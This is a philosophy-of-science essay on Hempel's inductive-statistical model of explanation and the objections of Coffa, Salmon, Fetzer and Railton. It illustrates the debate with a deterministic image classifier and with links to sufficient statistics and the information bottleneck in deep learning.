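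Nobody had an inductive logic powerful enough to calculate probabilities from everything science accepts, so Hempel proposed a "rough substitute": using the narrowest class for which the evidence supplies a statistical law. He also noticed that when we know an event happened, our total evidence includes that fact, which gives the event probability 1 without any law. We cannot just delete the fact, because other statements in the evidence may together entail it. For example, "Jones recovered or took penicillin" and "Jones recovered or did not take penicillin" together entail that Jones recovered, though neither does alone.

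In 1965 Hempel stated the requirement of maximal specificity in full, but still described it as showing how far the requirement of total evidence applies to explanations. By 1968 he thought this description confused two questions. The first is how strongly we should believe that Jones stayed well. The requirement of total evidence applies to this question, and after a clean blood test the answer is close to 1. The second is how strongly the laws and facts in an explanation support expecting Jones to stay well. Maximal specificity concerns only this second question, and the answer remains .95 after the blood test.

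This is an improvement because it separates having reason to believe that something happened from understanding why. But Hempel still needed *K* in the definition of explanation to specify which narrower classes matter, although he no longer needed it to measure belief.

### A ruler and a clinic

The lesion classifier can stand in for the disease. It flags 90% of photographs that show a ruler, and passes 95% of the photographs from one particular clinic. A photograph from that clinic shows a ruler, and the classifier flags it. A nurse who wants to know why learns the following facts one after another:

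| What the nurse learns | What explains the flag, relative to the nurse's *K* |
|---|---|
| The photograph shows a ruler, and the classifier flags 90% of photographs with rulers | The ruler (.9) |
| It comes from the clinic, and the classifier passes 95% of the clinic's photographs | Nothing |
| The classifier flags 97% of the clinic's photographs that show a ruler | The ruler and the clinic together (.97) |
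| The flash reflects off the ruler, and the classifier flags only 4% of the clinic's photographs in which this happens | Nothing |

In the second row, the nurse's *K* includes the fact that the photograph is one of the clinic's photographs with rulers, but no law about such photographs, so the ruler argument fails. The third row adds that law. The figures are compatible as long as few of the clinic's photographs show rulers. The last row puts the photograph in a still narrower class, where flags are rare. If the classifier had passed the photograph, there would have been no explanation in the first three rows and one with probability .96 in the last.

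As in the earlier case of the ink and the ruler, the nurse never has to retract anything. By the end, the nurse has less of an explanation than at the start, despite knowing more.

Suppose an engineer has the classifier's file, and the engineer's *K* contains all the weights, the photograph's pixel values and the law about working computers from the previous section. Hempel assumed that *K* includes all logical consequences of its contents, so it also contains the sentence that the classifier flags every photograph with exactly these pixels. The probability of a flag in that class is 1. This doesn't follow from probability theory alone, so the exception doesn't apply. Every argument from a lower percentage therefore fails and only a deduction is left, even if the engineer has never run the classifier on the photograph.

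The assumption about logical consequences is harmless for malaria, because doctors don't have premises from which they could deduce who will fall ill, but it matters a great deal for a network. Percentages can explain something to people who have the weights but have not worked out what follows from them only if *K* is limited to what they have worked out, which is not how Hempel defined it.

### Repairs to the requirement

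Critics soon found arguments for which the requirement gave the wrong result. W. C. Humphreys pointed out that any case belongs to some small group. If the nurse keeps the flagged photograph in a folder with three others, the share of flagged photographs in the folder must be a multiple of 25%. It cannot be 90%, so the ruler argument would fail because of the folder. Ryszard Wójcicki gave a different counterexample. Suppose most people recover with penicillin, but few people with a certain condition do. The class of people who "have the condition or are Jones" contains Jones by definition, and hardly anyone in it recovers. The requirement would therefore favour the argument that Jones was unlikely to recover, even if Jones doesn't have the condition.

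Hempel answered that statements about such classes are not laws. The description of a class in a statistical law must not, by logic alone, limit the class to finitely many members or guarantee that any named individual belongs to it. "Photographs with rulers" meets both requirements, while "these four photographs" and "has the condition or is Jones" do not. "Photographs from one clinic" seems acceptable too, since one of Hempel's examples is the weather on November days in Stanford.

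These conditions apply to descriptions, not classes. If only three photographs with rulers ever exist, "photographs with rulers" and a list of the three pick out the same class, but only the first can occur in a law. Hempel also admitted that the conditions are not sufficient. He invented the "fleagaroo jump", a jump that is either made by a flea and examined before the year 2000, or made by a kangaroo and not examined before then. "90% of fleagaroo jumps are shorter than a foot" satisfies both conditions, but no number of measured flea jumps would support what it implies about kangaroos. The I-S model therefore shares the D-N model's unsolved problem of what makes a generalisation a law.

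The most damaging counterexample came in 1966 from Richard Grandy, then a graduate student at Princeton. In 1965 Hempel had offered a proof that two conflicting arguments can never both pass. If *i* belongs to both *F* and *H*, it belongs to their overlap. If an argument from *F* makes *G* probable and an argument from *H* makes not-*G* probable, both probabilities would have to stay the same in the overlap. But the probabilities of *G* and not-*G* there must add up to 1, which is impossible if both are close to 1.

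Grandy saw that the proof forgets the exception for theorems of probability. Suppose that out of every 910 photographs the classifier flags 90, and that of the 820 it passes, 10 show a ruler and 810 do not. Consider two odd classes:

- Photographs that show a ruler or have a flag. There are 100, and 90 of them have a flag, so the probability of a flag is .9.
- Photographs that show no ruler or have a flag. There are 900, and 810 of them have no flag, so the probability of no flag is .9.

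A photograph in both classes must have a flag. The probability of a flag in the overlap is therefore 1, but only trivially, so we ignore the overlap under the exception, and both arguments pass. The same trick disguised Jones's recovery as a pair of either-or sentences. Requiring that *K* contain the outcome would eliminate the argument for no flag. It would still allow the argument that the photograph has a flag because it "shows a ruler or has a flag", even though that doesn't explain the flag.

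Hempel's revised requirement, RMS\*, concerns descriptions of the photograph. A description that fits the photograph according to *K* is statistically relevant if *K* also contains a law giving the probability of a flag for photographs of that description, and if the description does not logically settle whether there is a flag. A maximally specific description combines as many relevant descriptions as possible without settling the outcome, and there may be more than one. An argument from *p*(*G*, *F*) = *r* meets the requirement only if, according to *K*, the probability of *G* is also *r* under every maximally specific description and under every relevant description narrower than *F*.

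Grandy's two descriptions together settle the outcome, so each is maximally specific by itself. The argument that photographs which "show a ruler or have a flag" probably have a flag now passes only if the probability of a flag is also .9 under the other description. That probability is .1, so the argument fails, and its rival fails for the same reason. In general, two arguments that both pass must match the probability under the same maximally specific description, so they cannot conflict.

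The revision also answers Gerald Massey's complaint that the original requirement called for an absurd number of laws. Under the original requirement, if the nurse knew that the photograph was taken on a Tuesday, *K* had to contain a law about photographs taken on Tuesdays that show rulers. Under RMS\* the day doesn't matter unless *K* contains a law that makes it relevant. But this also makes some explanations easier to give when the explainer knows less. A nurse who knows which clinic the photograph came from, but has never seen the clinic's figures, can still explain the flag by the ruler. Once the nurse reads that the classifier passes 95% of that clinic's photographs, the nurse can no longer explain the flag that way.

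### What exactly is relative to knowledge

In 1965 Hempel wrote that statistical explanation of particular events is "essentially relative to a given knowledge situation". On this view, an argument can be an inductive-statistical (I-S) explanation of an event only relative to a set *K* of accepted sentences. The same argument, with the same true premises, may explain the event relative to one *K* but not another.

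A D-N explanation can be true whether or not anyone has reason to believe it. Hempel held that for I-S explanations, "true explanation" has no meaning apart from *K*. His 1968 definition requires that *K* contain the premises and the conclusion, that *r* be close to 1, that the statistical premise be lawlike, and that the argument satisfy RMS\*. It does not require the premises to be true, so if a hospital wrongly accepts that the classifier flags 90% of photographs with rulers, when the real figure is 20%, the ruler can still explain a flag relative to the hospital's *K*. Even if we required true premises, the explanation would still be relative, because RMS\* refers to *K*.

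Once we fix *K*, whether an argument satisfies the four conditions is a question of logic, not opinion, and a nurse can be wrong about the answer. The thesis does not cover every explanation that involves probabilities. From "the probability of a flag for a photograph with a ruler is .9" and "the results for different photographs are independent", we can deduce that the probability of three flags in a row is .729. Hempel called this deductive-statistical explanation. It explains one statistical law by others and needs no *K*, because like any deduction it cannot have a rival with true premises and the opposite conclusion.

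Hempel described making explanation relative to *K* as "bypassing (though not resolving)" the ambiguity. RMS\* ensures that nobody's *K* supports explanations of both outcomes, but true premises for both still exist. Coffa (1974), in *Hempel's Ambiguity*, argued for rejecting this "peculiar" dependence on knowledge. Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, instead gave up an assumption that had led Hempel to this dependence, namely that an explanation is an argument showing that the event was to be expected.

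## The objection that ignorance cannot make an explanation

When the nurse learned that the flash had reflected off the ruler, neither the classifier nor the photograph changed, but on Hempel's account the ruler no longer explained the flag. Hempel accepted this. Coffa thought it showed that the nurse had never had an explanation. He agreed that people who know too little to do better have to rely on statistics, but objected that not knowing about the flash cannot be part of what makes the ruler explain the flag.

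### Well-confirmed chairs

We can tie almost any concept to somebody's knowledge in a harmless way. We could call an object a "well-confirmed chair" for a person if that person has strong evidence that it is a chair. In a dark room, the same object may be a well-confirmed chair for someone who has sat on it but not for someone standing at the door. Anyone who knows what chairs and evidence are can understand the phrase. The person's knowledge affects only what evidence they have, not whether the object is a chair.

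Some concepts involve knowledge in another way. A stranger, for instance, is always a stranger to somebody who doesn't know them. Being a stranger isn't a fact about a person alone that some people have better evidence for than others.

A "well-confirmed D-N explanation" is an argument that we have good reason to think is a D-N explanation, just as a "well-confirmed chair" would be something we have good reason to think is a chair. Hempel had defined D-N explanations without mentioning anyone's reasons. Salmon points out in *The Second Decade (1958-67)* that we can be wrong about the laws in both D-N and I-S explanations, so this possibility of error doesn't show that D-N explanations depend on knowledge in the way I-S explanations do. If a D-N argument is correct in form and we accept all its premises, we may accept it as an explanation, though we might turn out to be mistaken. With an I-S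 argument that meets the same conditions, we still have to search the rest of our knowledge for a narrower class in which the probability is different.

On Hempel's view, an argument is an I-S explanation only relative to a body of knowledge *K*, just as a person is a stranger only relative to someone else. This makes it hard to say what a hospital has evidence for when it has good evidence for an I-S explanation. It may have evidence that the premises are true, but it can't have evidence that the argument is a true I-S explanation, since Hempel held that this phrase has no meaning apart from *K*. *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa* (Salmon, 1974) gives the example of seeing something move in the bushes, hearing the call of a cactus wren and then checking through binoculars. Each step gives better evidence that there is a wren in the bushes, but Hempel's account has no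 I-S explanation independent of *K* for evidence to support in the same way.

### Knowing all the truths

Why did Hempel think that there were no true I-S explanations, when he had no such doubts about D-N explanations? The reasoning that Coffa finds in Hempel comes roughly to three assumptions:

1. Two I-S arguments with true premises and opposite conclusions cannot both be true explanations.
2. Every I-S argument with true premises has a rival of this kind.
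3. The facts alone never favour one rival over the other. Only a body of accepted sentences can do that.

The occurrence of one of the two outcomes doesn't count as favouring an argument, because Hempel wanted an explanation to show that the outcome was to be expected. Suppose some I-S argument were a true explanation. By the second assumption it has a rival, and by the third the rival has an equal claim to be a true explanation. By the first assumption, they can't both be true explanations. So no I-S argument is a true explanation, and we can have at most an explanation relative to some *K*.

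But Hempel also claimed that, within any *K*, maximal specificity eliminates one of the rivals and still leaves some explanations. This clashes with the three assumptions when *K* is the set *T* of all the true sentences in some language, which is the *K* of a being who knows everything. *T* has every property that Hempel required of a *K*. It is consistent because truths never contradict each other, it contains all its own logical consequences because whatever follows from truths is true, and it contains probability theory.

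Now apply the requirement to *T*. There are two possibilities.

- Some I-S argument passes. Its rival then fails, so *T* favours one over the other. But which sentences belong to *T* depends only on the facts and not on what anyone accepts. The third assumption is therefore false, and we can define a true I-S explanation as one that passes relative to *T*, without mentioning anybody's knowledge.
- No I-S argument passes. The three assumptions survive, but a being who knows everything has no I-S explanations at all.

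Hempel insisted that I-S explanations are *essentially* relative to knowledge, which rules out the first possibility and leaves the second. According to Salmon, Coffa has shown that God could not construct an I-S explanation of any physical event, because God is omniscient rather than because God's power is limited.

The definition doesn't limit the size of *K*, so it doesn't help Hempel much to object that no scientific community will ever accept every truth and that *T* therefore isn't a real knowledge situation. Anyone who added a limit would have to say how much ignorance an explanation needs, and why.

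Anyone who added a limit would have to say how much ignorance an explanation needs, and why.

The nurse's first explanation shows the problem most clearly. On Hempel's account, it counts as an explanation partly because the nurse's *K* contains nothing that spoils it, but this has no bearing on what the software did. Railton (1989) likewise finds it odd that a valid explanation should be available on the basis of limited evidence.

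### Deductions with premises missing

If there are no true I-S explanations, it is unclear what a probability of .95 measures. Salmon suggests that it measures how close an argument comes to being a deduction. On this reading, Hempel had one ideal of explanation, the D-N model, which I-S explanations only approximate. He required high probabilities to keep them as close to that ideal as possible, and *K* matters because it limits how close anyone can get.

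Salmon compares I-S explanations to enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise, such as "Socrates is human, so Socrates is mortal". If we supply the missing premise, the argument becomes valid but is no longer an enthymeme. Similarly, if we improve an I-S explanation until nothing is missing, it becomes a D-N explanation. Salmon also draws an analogy with his collie. One could buy or breed a better collie, but never the ideal collie, because the ideal isn't a dog, just as an ideal I-S explanation would no longer be an I-S explanation.

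The comparison with enthymemes is helpful, but it doesn't quite fit the lesion classifier. When we add "all humans are mortal" to the argument about Socrates, the conclusion still depends on the original premise. When an engineer replays the classifier on the photograph, the engineer can deduce the output without the nurse's premise that the classifier flags 90% of photographs with rulers, and so has replaced the nurse's argument rather than completed it.

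Learning more also did not bring the nurse steadily closer to a deduction, since the explanation appeared or disappeared with each new fact. An argument with a high probability is nearly conclusive, but it may still omit important facts. The nurse's strongest argument, with a probability of .97, omitted the reflection from the flash, and including it reversed the odds.

### Whether Hempel assumed determinism

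Salmon traces the whole difficulty to the classes in which I-S explanations place events. A class is objectively homogeneous for an outcome if no relevant way of dividing it changes the outcome's probability, whether or not anyone knows this. A class is trivially homogeneous if all or none of its members have the outcome. The interesting question is whether a class can also be homogeneous when only some of its members have it.

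Salmon thought physics supplies examples. In a piece of radioactive material, some atoms decay within an hour and others don't. When physicists fire a beam of electrons at a barrier, some pass through and some bounce back. A beam of silver atoms sent through a suitable magnetic field splits, with some atoms going up and others down. Salmon held that in each case there is no way to divide the atoms or electrons beforehand into groups with different probabilities. If he was right, even a being who knew everything would have to explain these events by probabilities.

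The claim that such a being would never do so means that every mixed class can be divided further until the outcome is settled. This looks like determinism, the view that earlier conditions and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Salmon concluded that Hempel had tacitly committed himself to determinism, though he conceded in a note that Hempel never argued from it. Salmon believed that determinism was false, but the complaint doesn't depend on that. Physicists have to find out whether the world is deterministic, and a definition of explanation shouldn't presuppose the answer.

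The charge may be too hasty, because there are other ways to arrive at Hempel's position. One starts from the fact that *T* includes truths about what happened afterwards. Given radon's half-life, a radon atom has a probability of about .999 of decaying within 38 days. Suppose a detector beside the atom clicks, and that 99.99% of atoms whose detectors click have decayed. Atoms whose detectors click form a narrower class with a different probability, so the argument from the half-life fails relative to *T*, even if nothing determined when the atom would decay. The requirement is at fault here, because it lets an effect of the decay count against an explanation of the decay. Anyone who wants objective statistical explanations has to say which ways of dividing a class are allowed.

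Fetzer (1977) traces this dependence on knowledge to the idea that probabilities are frequencies. If we describe an event in enough detail, it is the only one of its kind, and the frequency of the outcome in a class of one is either 0 or 1. If probabilities are frequencies, then no explanation is irreducibly statistical, and only the explainer's limited knowledge can keep the class larger than one. This is a problem for anyone who defines probability by frequency, but the criticism applies less well to Hempel, who gave a probability of 1/4 to a result on a die that nobody ever threw.

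Salmon (1977), in *Indeterminism and Epistemic Relativization*, asks whether indeterminism still makes sense if classes are homogeneous only relative to what somebody knows. "Objectively homogeneous" would then seem to make no sense, and indeterminism appears to be the claim that some mixed classes are objectively homogeneous. A theory of explanation with this consequence has a serious problem, because physicists who say that nothing determines when a radon atom decays would be saying something unintelligible, rather than something true or false about radon.

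### A classifier leaves nothing to chance

Anyone with the lesion classifier's file can check that it is deterministic by running the same photograph twice. So whatever we decide about radon, the percentages in a nurse's explanation come from what the nurse doesn't know, not from chance in the classifier.

The earlier toy classifier scores a photograph as 4 × ink + 2 × border + 2 × colour − 3 and flags it if the score is 0 or more. In a hypothetical set of 100 photographs of lesions with irregular borders, 60 have ink, 30 have no ink but uneven colour, and 10 have neither.

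| Photographs with an irregular border | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 90% |
| Without ink | 40 | 75% |
| Without ink, with uneven colour | 30 | 100% |
| Without ink, with even colour | 10 | 0% |

"The classifier flags 90% of lesions with irregular borders" is true of this collection, but nothing in the formula corresponds to 90%. The figure depends on how often ink and uneven colour accompany an irregular border. At a clinic whose surgeons never draw on the skin, the same classifier might flag 75% of such lesions.

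In a real network, the class of photographs with exactly the same pixel values determines the output, as it did for the engineer. Hempel's ban on listing particular cases doesn't exclude this class, because people can submit the same image any number of times. For a language model, the description also has to include the state of the pseudo-random generator and anything else that affects the arithmetic. A stray particle could flip a bit in memory, but such faults are rare and nobody uses them to explain ordinary outputs.

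Coffa's second possibility therefore holds for single outputs of such a network, because no I-S argument for them passes relative to all the truths. Anyone who can work out what follows from the weights, the pixels and the law about working computers can rule out these arguments from those facts alone, and the developers have the weights and pixels on disk.

The nurse's 90% gives someone without the file a reason to have expected the flag. It may also suggest that the ruler contributed to the flag, but only weakly, since a classifier that flagged 90% of all photographs would flag 90% of those with rulers too. To find out whether it did, the nurse can ask a technician to erase the ruler and run the classifier again. The result depends on the network and the photograph, not on what the nurse knows.

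The percentage is better suited to explaining why the classifier tends to flag about 900 of every 1,000 photographs with rulers. If each photograph has a probability of .9 of being one that the classifier flags, independently of the others, we can deduce that the number flagged will be between 880 and 920 with a probability of about .97. This is one of Hempel's deductive-statistical explanations, so it does not need *K*. The probabilities concern which photographs the classifier receives, and the classifier itself is still deterministic.

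### What can be said for Hempel

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Hempel wrote in 1968 that the point of an explanation is to exhibit an event "as nomically expectable", which means as something to be expected given the laws. He did not think that a nurse's ignorance causes flags. On this view, Coffa's all-knowing being is not a problem, because it can deduce every event that can be deduced and needs nothing weaker. It would not need weather forecasts either, but forecasts are still useful to people. People who can't see the classifier's file still want to know whether a flag was to be expected, and the best answer depends on what else they know.

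This is a good defence of using I-S arguments, but a weaker one of calling them explanations. The probability in an I-S explanation is relative to its premises, so in that sense the ruler still makes the flag expectable to degree .9 after the nurse learns about the flash. Hempel introduced *K* to eliminate rival arguments, and the idea of expectability gives no separate reason to include it.

In *Probable Explanation*, Mellor (1976) keeps Hempel's demand that an explanation make what it explains highly probable, but drops the reference to knowledge. He says the probability has to be objective, because people's expectations don't explain why coins land tails. If we toss a fair coin ten times, the chance of at least one tail is about .999, and on Mellor's view this chance results from the fairness of the coin.

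It is also somewhat unclear what Hempel meant by calling these explanations arguments. Salmon, in *Hempel's Conception of Inductive Inference in Inductive-Statistical Explanation*, distinguishes two readings. On the first, the premises entitle us to accept the conclusion, as in an ordinary argument. On the second, the explanation only states how strongly the premises support the conclusion, so the support need not be strong. The nurse would then still have an explanation after learning about the flash, with a probability of .04. But it would no longer show that the flag was to be expected, so this defence of Hempel would not serve its purpose.

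Hempel's own writing gives some support to both sides. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, noticed that Hempel's long essay of 1965 begins by calling an explanation an argument that an event "was to be expected", and ends by saying that explanations show how phenomena "fit into a nomic nexus", or network of laws. Salmon suspects that Hempel overlooked the difference. An event can fit into a network of laws even if nobody is in a position to expect it, so the closing description does not support the view that explanations are relative to knowledge.

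Hempel also appeals to scientific practice, as he had already done against Scriven. Doctors and physicists routinely use statistics to explain particular events. Perhaps we should distrust a philosophical argument that implies they are all mistaken.

Coffa's answer, in essence, is that if Hempel is right about what these arguments are, the fact that people accept them in practice doesn't show that they explain anything. Coffa compared them to placebos, which soothe only those who don't know what they are taking. The practice of physicists seems to favour Coffa in any case. Those who cite the half-life of radon normally think that it would still be the right explanation even if they had known everything about the sample beforehand. Doctors who cite penicillin are a better case for Hempel, since most would admit that further facts about the patient might change the odds. But they might also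 admit that they had explained the recovery only in part.

Salmon proposed starting instead with an account of statistical explanation that doesn't take its standards from deduction. The account would centre on objective homogeneity and statistical relevance, and would no longer require high probabilities. D-N explanation would become the limiting case in which the probability is 1. The physicist could then give a true statistical explanation of an atom's decay, provided that the decay really is a matter of chance. A single output of the lesion classifier could have only a D-N explanation.

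## Statistical explanations that rest on chance instead of ignorance

In Salmon's account of statistical explanation, we ask why this *A* is also *B*. For example, Salmon observes that people ask why this streptococcus infection disappeared, not just why this thing disappeared. The question therefore supplies both a class *A* and an outcome *B*. A further factor *C* is statistically relevant if *B* has a different probability among the *A*s with *C* than among *A*s in general. To explain the case, we divide *A* by relevant factors until every subclass is objectively homogeneous. Then we state the probability of *B* in each subclass and say which one the case belongs to.

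This statistical-relevance model doesn't include *K*, because whether a class is homogeneous depends on the facts. Salmon calls a class "epistemically homogeneous" when we suspect it could be divided further but don't know how. The explanation is also no longer an argument, so none of its probabilities has to be high.

No two subclasses may have the same probability, which excludes irrelevant factors such as the birth control pills and the hospital logo. In the previous section's example, the toy classifier flagged 90 of the 100 photographs of lesions with irregular borders. It flagged all 60 with ink and all 30 with uneven colour but no ink, so these two groups have to merge. This leaves one subclass of 90 photographs with ink or uneven colour, all flagged, and another of 10 with neither, none flagged.

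Salmon also measures how far a class is from being homogeneous. He assigns each member the probability of its final subclass, takes the variance of these numbers and multiplies it by 4. Here 90 photographs get 1 and 10 get 0, so the variance is .09 and the result is .36. An equal mixture of tosses with two-headed and two-tailed coins gets the maximum value, 1.

The merging can obscure which feature raised a photograph's score. If a photograph has ink and even colour, Salmon's division records only that it has ink or uneven colour, although it was plainly the ink that raised the score.

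### Paresis and other improbable events

Paresis is a late form of syphilis that only people with untreated latent syphilis develop. About 25% of them do, according to Salmon. Doctors explain a patient's paresis by citing the untreated syphilis. This doesn't count as an explanation on Hempel's model, because a patient with untreated syphilis is more likely to escape paresis than to develop it. It does count on Salmon's account, because the syphilis puts the patient in a class where the probability of paresis is .25, while for everyone outside that class it is 0.

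Salmon accepts that the doctors may have only part of an explanation and that medicine may yet find out which quarter of the patients will develop paresis, so the paresis case alone doesn't settle the dispute. A better example is an alloy of uranium-238 and lead-206 in which one atom decays during a particular minute. The atom decays because it is uranium, whereas the lead is stable. Its probability of decaying in that minute is still tiny, and according to physics there is no further factor to find.

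An explanation can even lower the probability of the event it explains. Suppose a game uses two bent pennies equally often, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. A toss comes up heads, and the player used the penny biased towards tails. Salmon counts the use of that penny as explaining the heads, although it lowers the probability of heads from .5 to .1. Many people would rather say that the toss came up heads despite the penny.

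Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, gives a better reason to drop the requirement that an explanation make the outcome highly probable. His example is a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's view, we can explain why it stopped on red, but not why it stopped on black or at any particular red stop, even though it can land on red only by stopping at one of them. Railton agrees with Richard Jeffrey that the same understanding of the wheel explains every outcome.

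If so, some questions have no answer. For example, nothing explains why one patient develops paresis and another with the same history doesn't, if their class really is homogeneous.

### Partitions and sufficient statistics

In *Understanding Deep Learning with Statistical Relevance*, Räz (2022) proves that Salmon's partitions are equivalent to minimal sufficient statistics. A statistic is any function of the data, such as an average. It is sufficient for an outcome if, once we know its value, the rest of the data doesn't change the outcome's probability. A sufficient statistic is minimal if we can compute it from every other sufficient statistic, so it keeps no more detail than it needs to be sufficient.

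The theorem rests on the fact that a statistic sorts cases into groups that share a value. If the statistic is sufficient, each group is homogeneous. If it is also minimal, no two groups have the same probabilities, since otherwise we could merge them and keep less information.

Suppose four kinds of photograph are equally common, and we want to explain which lesions are malignant:

| Photograph | Share malignant |
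|---|---|
| Ink and a ruler | 60% |
| Ink, no ruler | 60% |
| A ruler, no ink | 20% |
| Neither | 20% |

Recording both features is sufficient but not minimal, because the ruler makes no difference once we know about the ink. Recording only the ink is sufficient and minimal, and it gives Salmon's partition into two classes. We can also count this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers:

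| What we record | Bits about the photograph | Bits about the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ink and ruler | 2 | 0.125 |
| Ink | 1 | 0.125 |
| Ruler | 1 | 0 |

The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, finds a summary *T* of the data *X* that keeps information about an outcome *Y* and discards the rest. It minimises *I*(*X*;*T*) − β*I*(*T*;*Y*), where *I* is the information that one quantity carries about another and β sets the weight given to keeping information about *Y*. If the summary must keep all the information about *Y*, the best one is a minimal sufficient statistic. Tishby and others later proposed that the layers of a network approach such summaries during training. If they are right, a trained layer contains something close to a homogeneous partition. Räz uses this idea to connect Salmon's model with deep learning.

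The connection is much less certain than the theorem. *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Saxe et al., 2018) found that whether layers discarded information depended on the neurons' activation function, and that networks that discarded none could still do well on new cases. Information loss is also hard to measure. If no two photographs produce exactly the same activations in a layer, those activations still identify the photograph, so no information has been lost. Researchers usually see a loss only after rounding the activations or adding noise, and the amount depends on how they do it.

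Another problem is that the partition concerns which lesions are malignant, whereas the nurse wants to know why the classifier flagged one. Letting *Y* be the flag instead doesn't help, because the classifier is deterministic. Every photograph then has a probability of 0 or 1 of being flagged, so the minimal sufficient statistic just sorts photographs into the flagged and the unflagged. Saying that a photograph belongs to the flagged group doesn't explain why it was flagged.

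### Running the network to divide the class

Salmon had a rule against such divisions. It comes from the mathematician Richard von Mises, who allowed us to divide a series of events only by a "place selection", which decides whether to include an event without using its outcome. If the outcome is the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, "every draw with the left hand" is a place selection but "every red draw" isn't. "Every draw of a ball whose colour is at the opposite end of the spectrum from violet" isn't one either, because it still selects draws by colour, even though it doesn't mention red.

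The class "photographs that the classifier flags" fails this test. But suppose an engineer runs a copy of the classifier on each photograph the night before the original runs, and sorts the photographs by the copy's answers. The engineer hasn't used the original's output, which doesn't exist yet. Under a literal reading of the rule, this sorting is a place selection, and it divides every mixed class into subclasses in which the original flags either all the photographs or none.

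We could rule out running a copy of the network on the grounds that it amounts to looking at the outcome. We would then have to say how much computation is too much, because the engineer could instead run every layer but the last, or use a shorter formula that gives the same answers. Any cut-off would seem arbitrary, and if we set it at what the explainer can compute, the definition would again depend on the explainer.

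Alonzo Church proposed in 1940 that a place selection is any rule that a mechanical procedure can carry out. Running a network easily meets that standard. Cryptographers use a stricter one, under which a sequence is pseudo-random if no reasonably fast program can tell it from a random one. This makes randomness relative to an amount of computation, but not to anyone's beliefs. This definition suits a generator whose starting state is secret, but not the classifier, because anyone who has the file can run the classifier in a fraction of a second.

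So the division seems admissible, and the mixed classes are not homogeneous. But this raises a second problem, because the copy's answer predicts the flag perfectly even though it did not produce it.

Salmon had met a similar problem with barometers. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable but doesn't explain it. He answered that the drop in atmospheric pressure "screens off" the barometer. Once we know that the pressure has dropped over a wide area, the barometer reading no longer changes the probability of a storm. But if we know only the reading, learning the pressure can still change that probability, because the barometer may be faulty or someone may have tampered with it.

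This works only because barometers are imperfect. The copy of the classifier never differs from the original. Given either the pixels or the copy's answer, the other doesn't change the probability of a flag, so we can't use the statistics to show that the pixels explain the flag and the copy doesn't.

### Relevance by law

Coffa thought that statistics are only evidence of explanatory relevance. In an example he takes from Scriven, an atom bomb falls on a bridge, but dynamite on the main span destroys the bridge a fraction of a second before the bomb explodes. Dynamite makes no difference to the probability that a bridge will be destroyed a moment later when an atom bomb is about to explode there, but it still explains why this bridge collapsed. Conversely, Texan philosophers born while a Chinese mandarin was sneezing might happen to be richer than other Texan philosophers, but no law of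 nature connects the sneeze with wealth.

Coffa therefore replaces statistical relevance with nomic, or lawful, relevance. One property is relevant to another if a law determines that changes in the first generate changes in the second. This definition correctly excludes the copy, because altering it doesn't change the original's score. The ink in the photograph is relevant, since erasing it lowers the score.

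On Coffa's account, we explain an event by citing a property so specific that, under the laws of nature, no other property the thing has at the time would change the outcome. For events that are not determined, Coffa appeals to propensities. A propensity is the strength of a particular physical set-up's tendency to produce an outcome, such as a nucleus's tendency to decay. Because a propensity belongs to a single case, we don't need to choose a reference class. Coffa admitted that the idea was obscure and offered only a sketch of it.

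In *Statistical Explanations*, Fetzer argues that Hempel's model needs two changes. An objective requirement of relevance has to replace maximal specificity, and an objective probability has to replace the one that links the premises to the conclusion, because that probability is also relative to evidence in *K*. Unlike Railton, who gave up expectability altogether, Fetzer keeps Hempel's idea that explanations show an event to be expectable given the laws, but he allows the expectation to be weak.

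### Railton's chance mechanisms

A nucleus of uranium-238 lasts 6.5 billion years on average. Railton explains the decay of one such nucleus in four steps:

1. Nuclear theory entails that every uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − e^(−λ*t*) of emitting an alpha particle in any period of length *t*, unless outside radiation disturbs it. The constant λ is the same for all of them.
2. This was an undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus.
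3. So it had this probability, which for one year is about 1 in 6.5 billion.
4. (And it did emit an alpha particle.)

The first three steps are an ordinary deduction whose conclusion is a probability, and the fourth only reports what happened. If the nucleus had stayed intact, the explanation would have been the same except for the words in parentheses. Railton calls this the deductive-nomological-probabilistic, or D-N-P, model.

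Much of the explanation lies in how the law in the first step follows from the theory. An alpha particle inside the nucleus has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around it is 24.2 million electronvolts high. The particle could never get out in classical physics, but its equation in quantum mechanics gives it a small probability of being outside the barrier. Railton thinks a law without such a mechanism explains poorly, as when we explain bad weather by a fall in air pressure without saying how one leads to the other.

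Hempel needed *K*, the body of accepted knowledge, to rule out arguments that used too broad a class, whereas Railton needs only true premises. Suppose physicists discovered that uranium-238 comes in two hidden kinds with different decay rates. On Hempel's account, the old explanation was acceptable relative to what they knew before. On Railton's account, its law was false because it gave all nuclei one probability that none of them had, and what physicists knew affected only whether the explanation seemed true.

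The model also handles the case of a detector that clicks after an atom decays. The click is good evidence of the decay, but it doesn't change the atom's earlier probability of decaying, so the law remains true. Railton's model handles runs of luck in the same way. If a random coin happened to land heads on every even-numbered toss and no others, its probability of heads would still have been 1/2 each time.

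All this depends on single events having objective probabilities, and Railton concedes that propensities are "notoriously unclear". *Probabilistic Explanations* describes a further objection, from Joseph Hanna, that an event usually has no single propensity because its propensity keeps changing until it happens. *Objective Homogeneity Relativized* (1986) argues that there is no objective basis for choosing which moment's probability to use, so the choice depends on our interests. Uranium avoids this problem because an intact nucleus has the same probability of decay at any age, but this kind of constancy is rare.

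### What could serve as chance in a network

Railton writes that "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance," and gives a medical example that closely fits the lesion classifier. About 99% of people with infectious mononucleosis get swollen lymph glands. If the disease fails at random to cause swelling in the other 1%, the 99% figure is a law and can explain a patient's swelling. If instead everyone in some initial condition gets the swelling and nobody else does, the figure is only the frequency of that condition among patients, and no statistical explanation is possible.

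The distribution of inputs is like the second case. The 90% flag rate for a clinic's photographs with rulers depends on what else those photographs show, so it can help explain how many flags the clinic sees, but not why any single photograph was flagged. Once we specify the clinic and the period, which is part of asking the question, the rate doesn't depend on what anybody knows.

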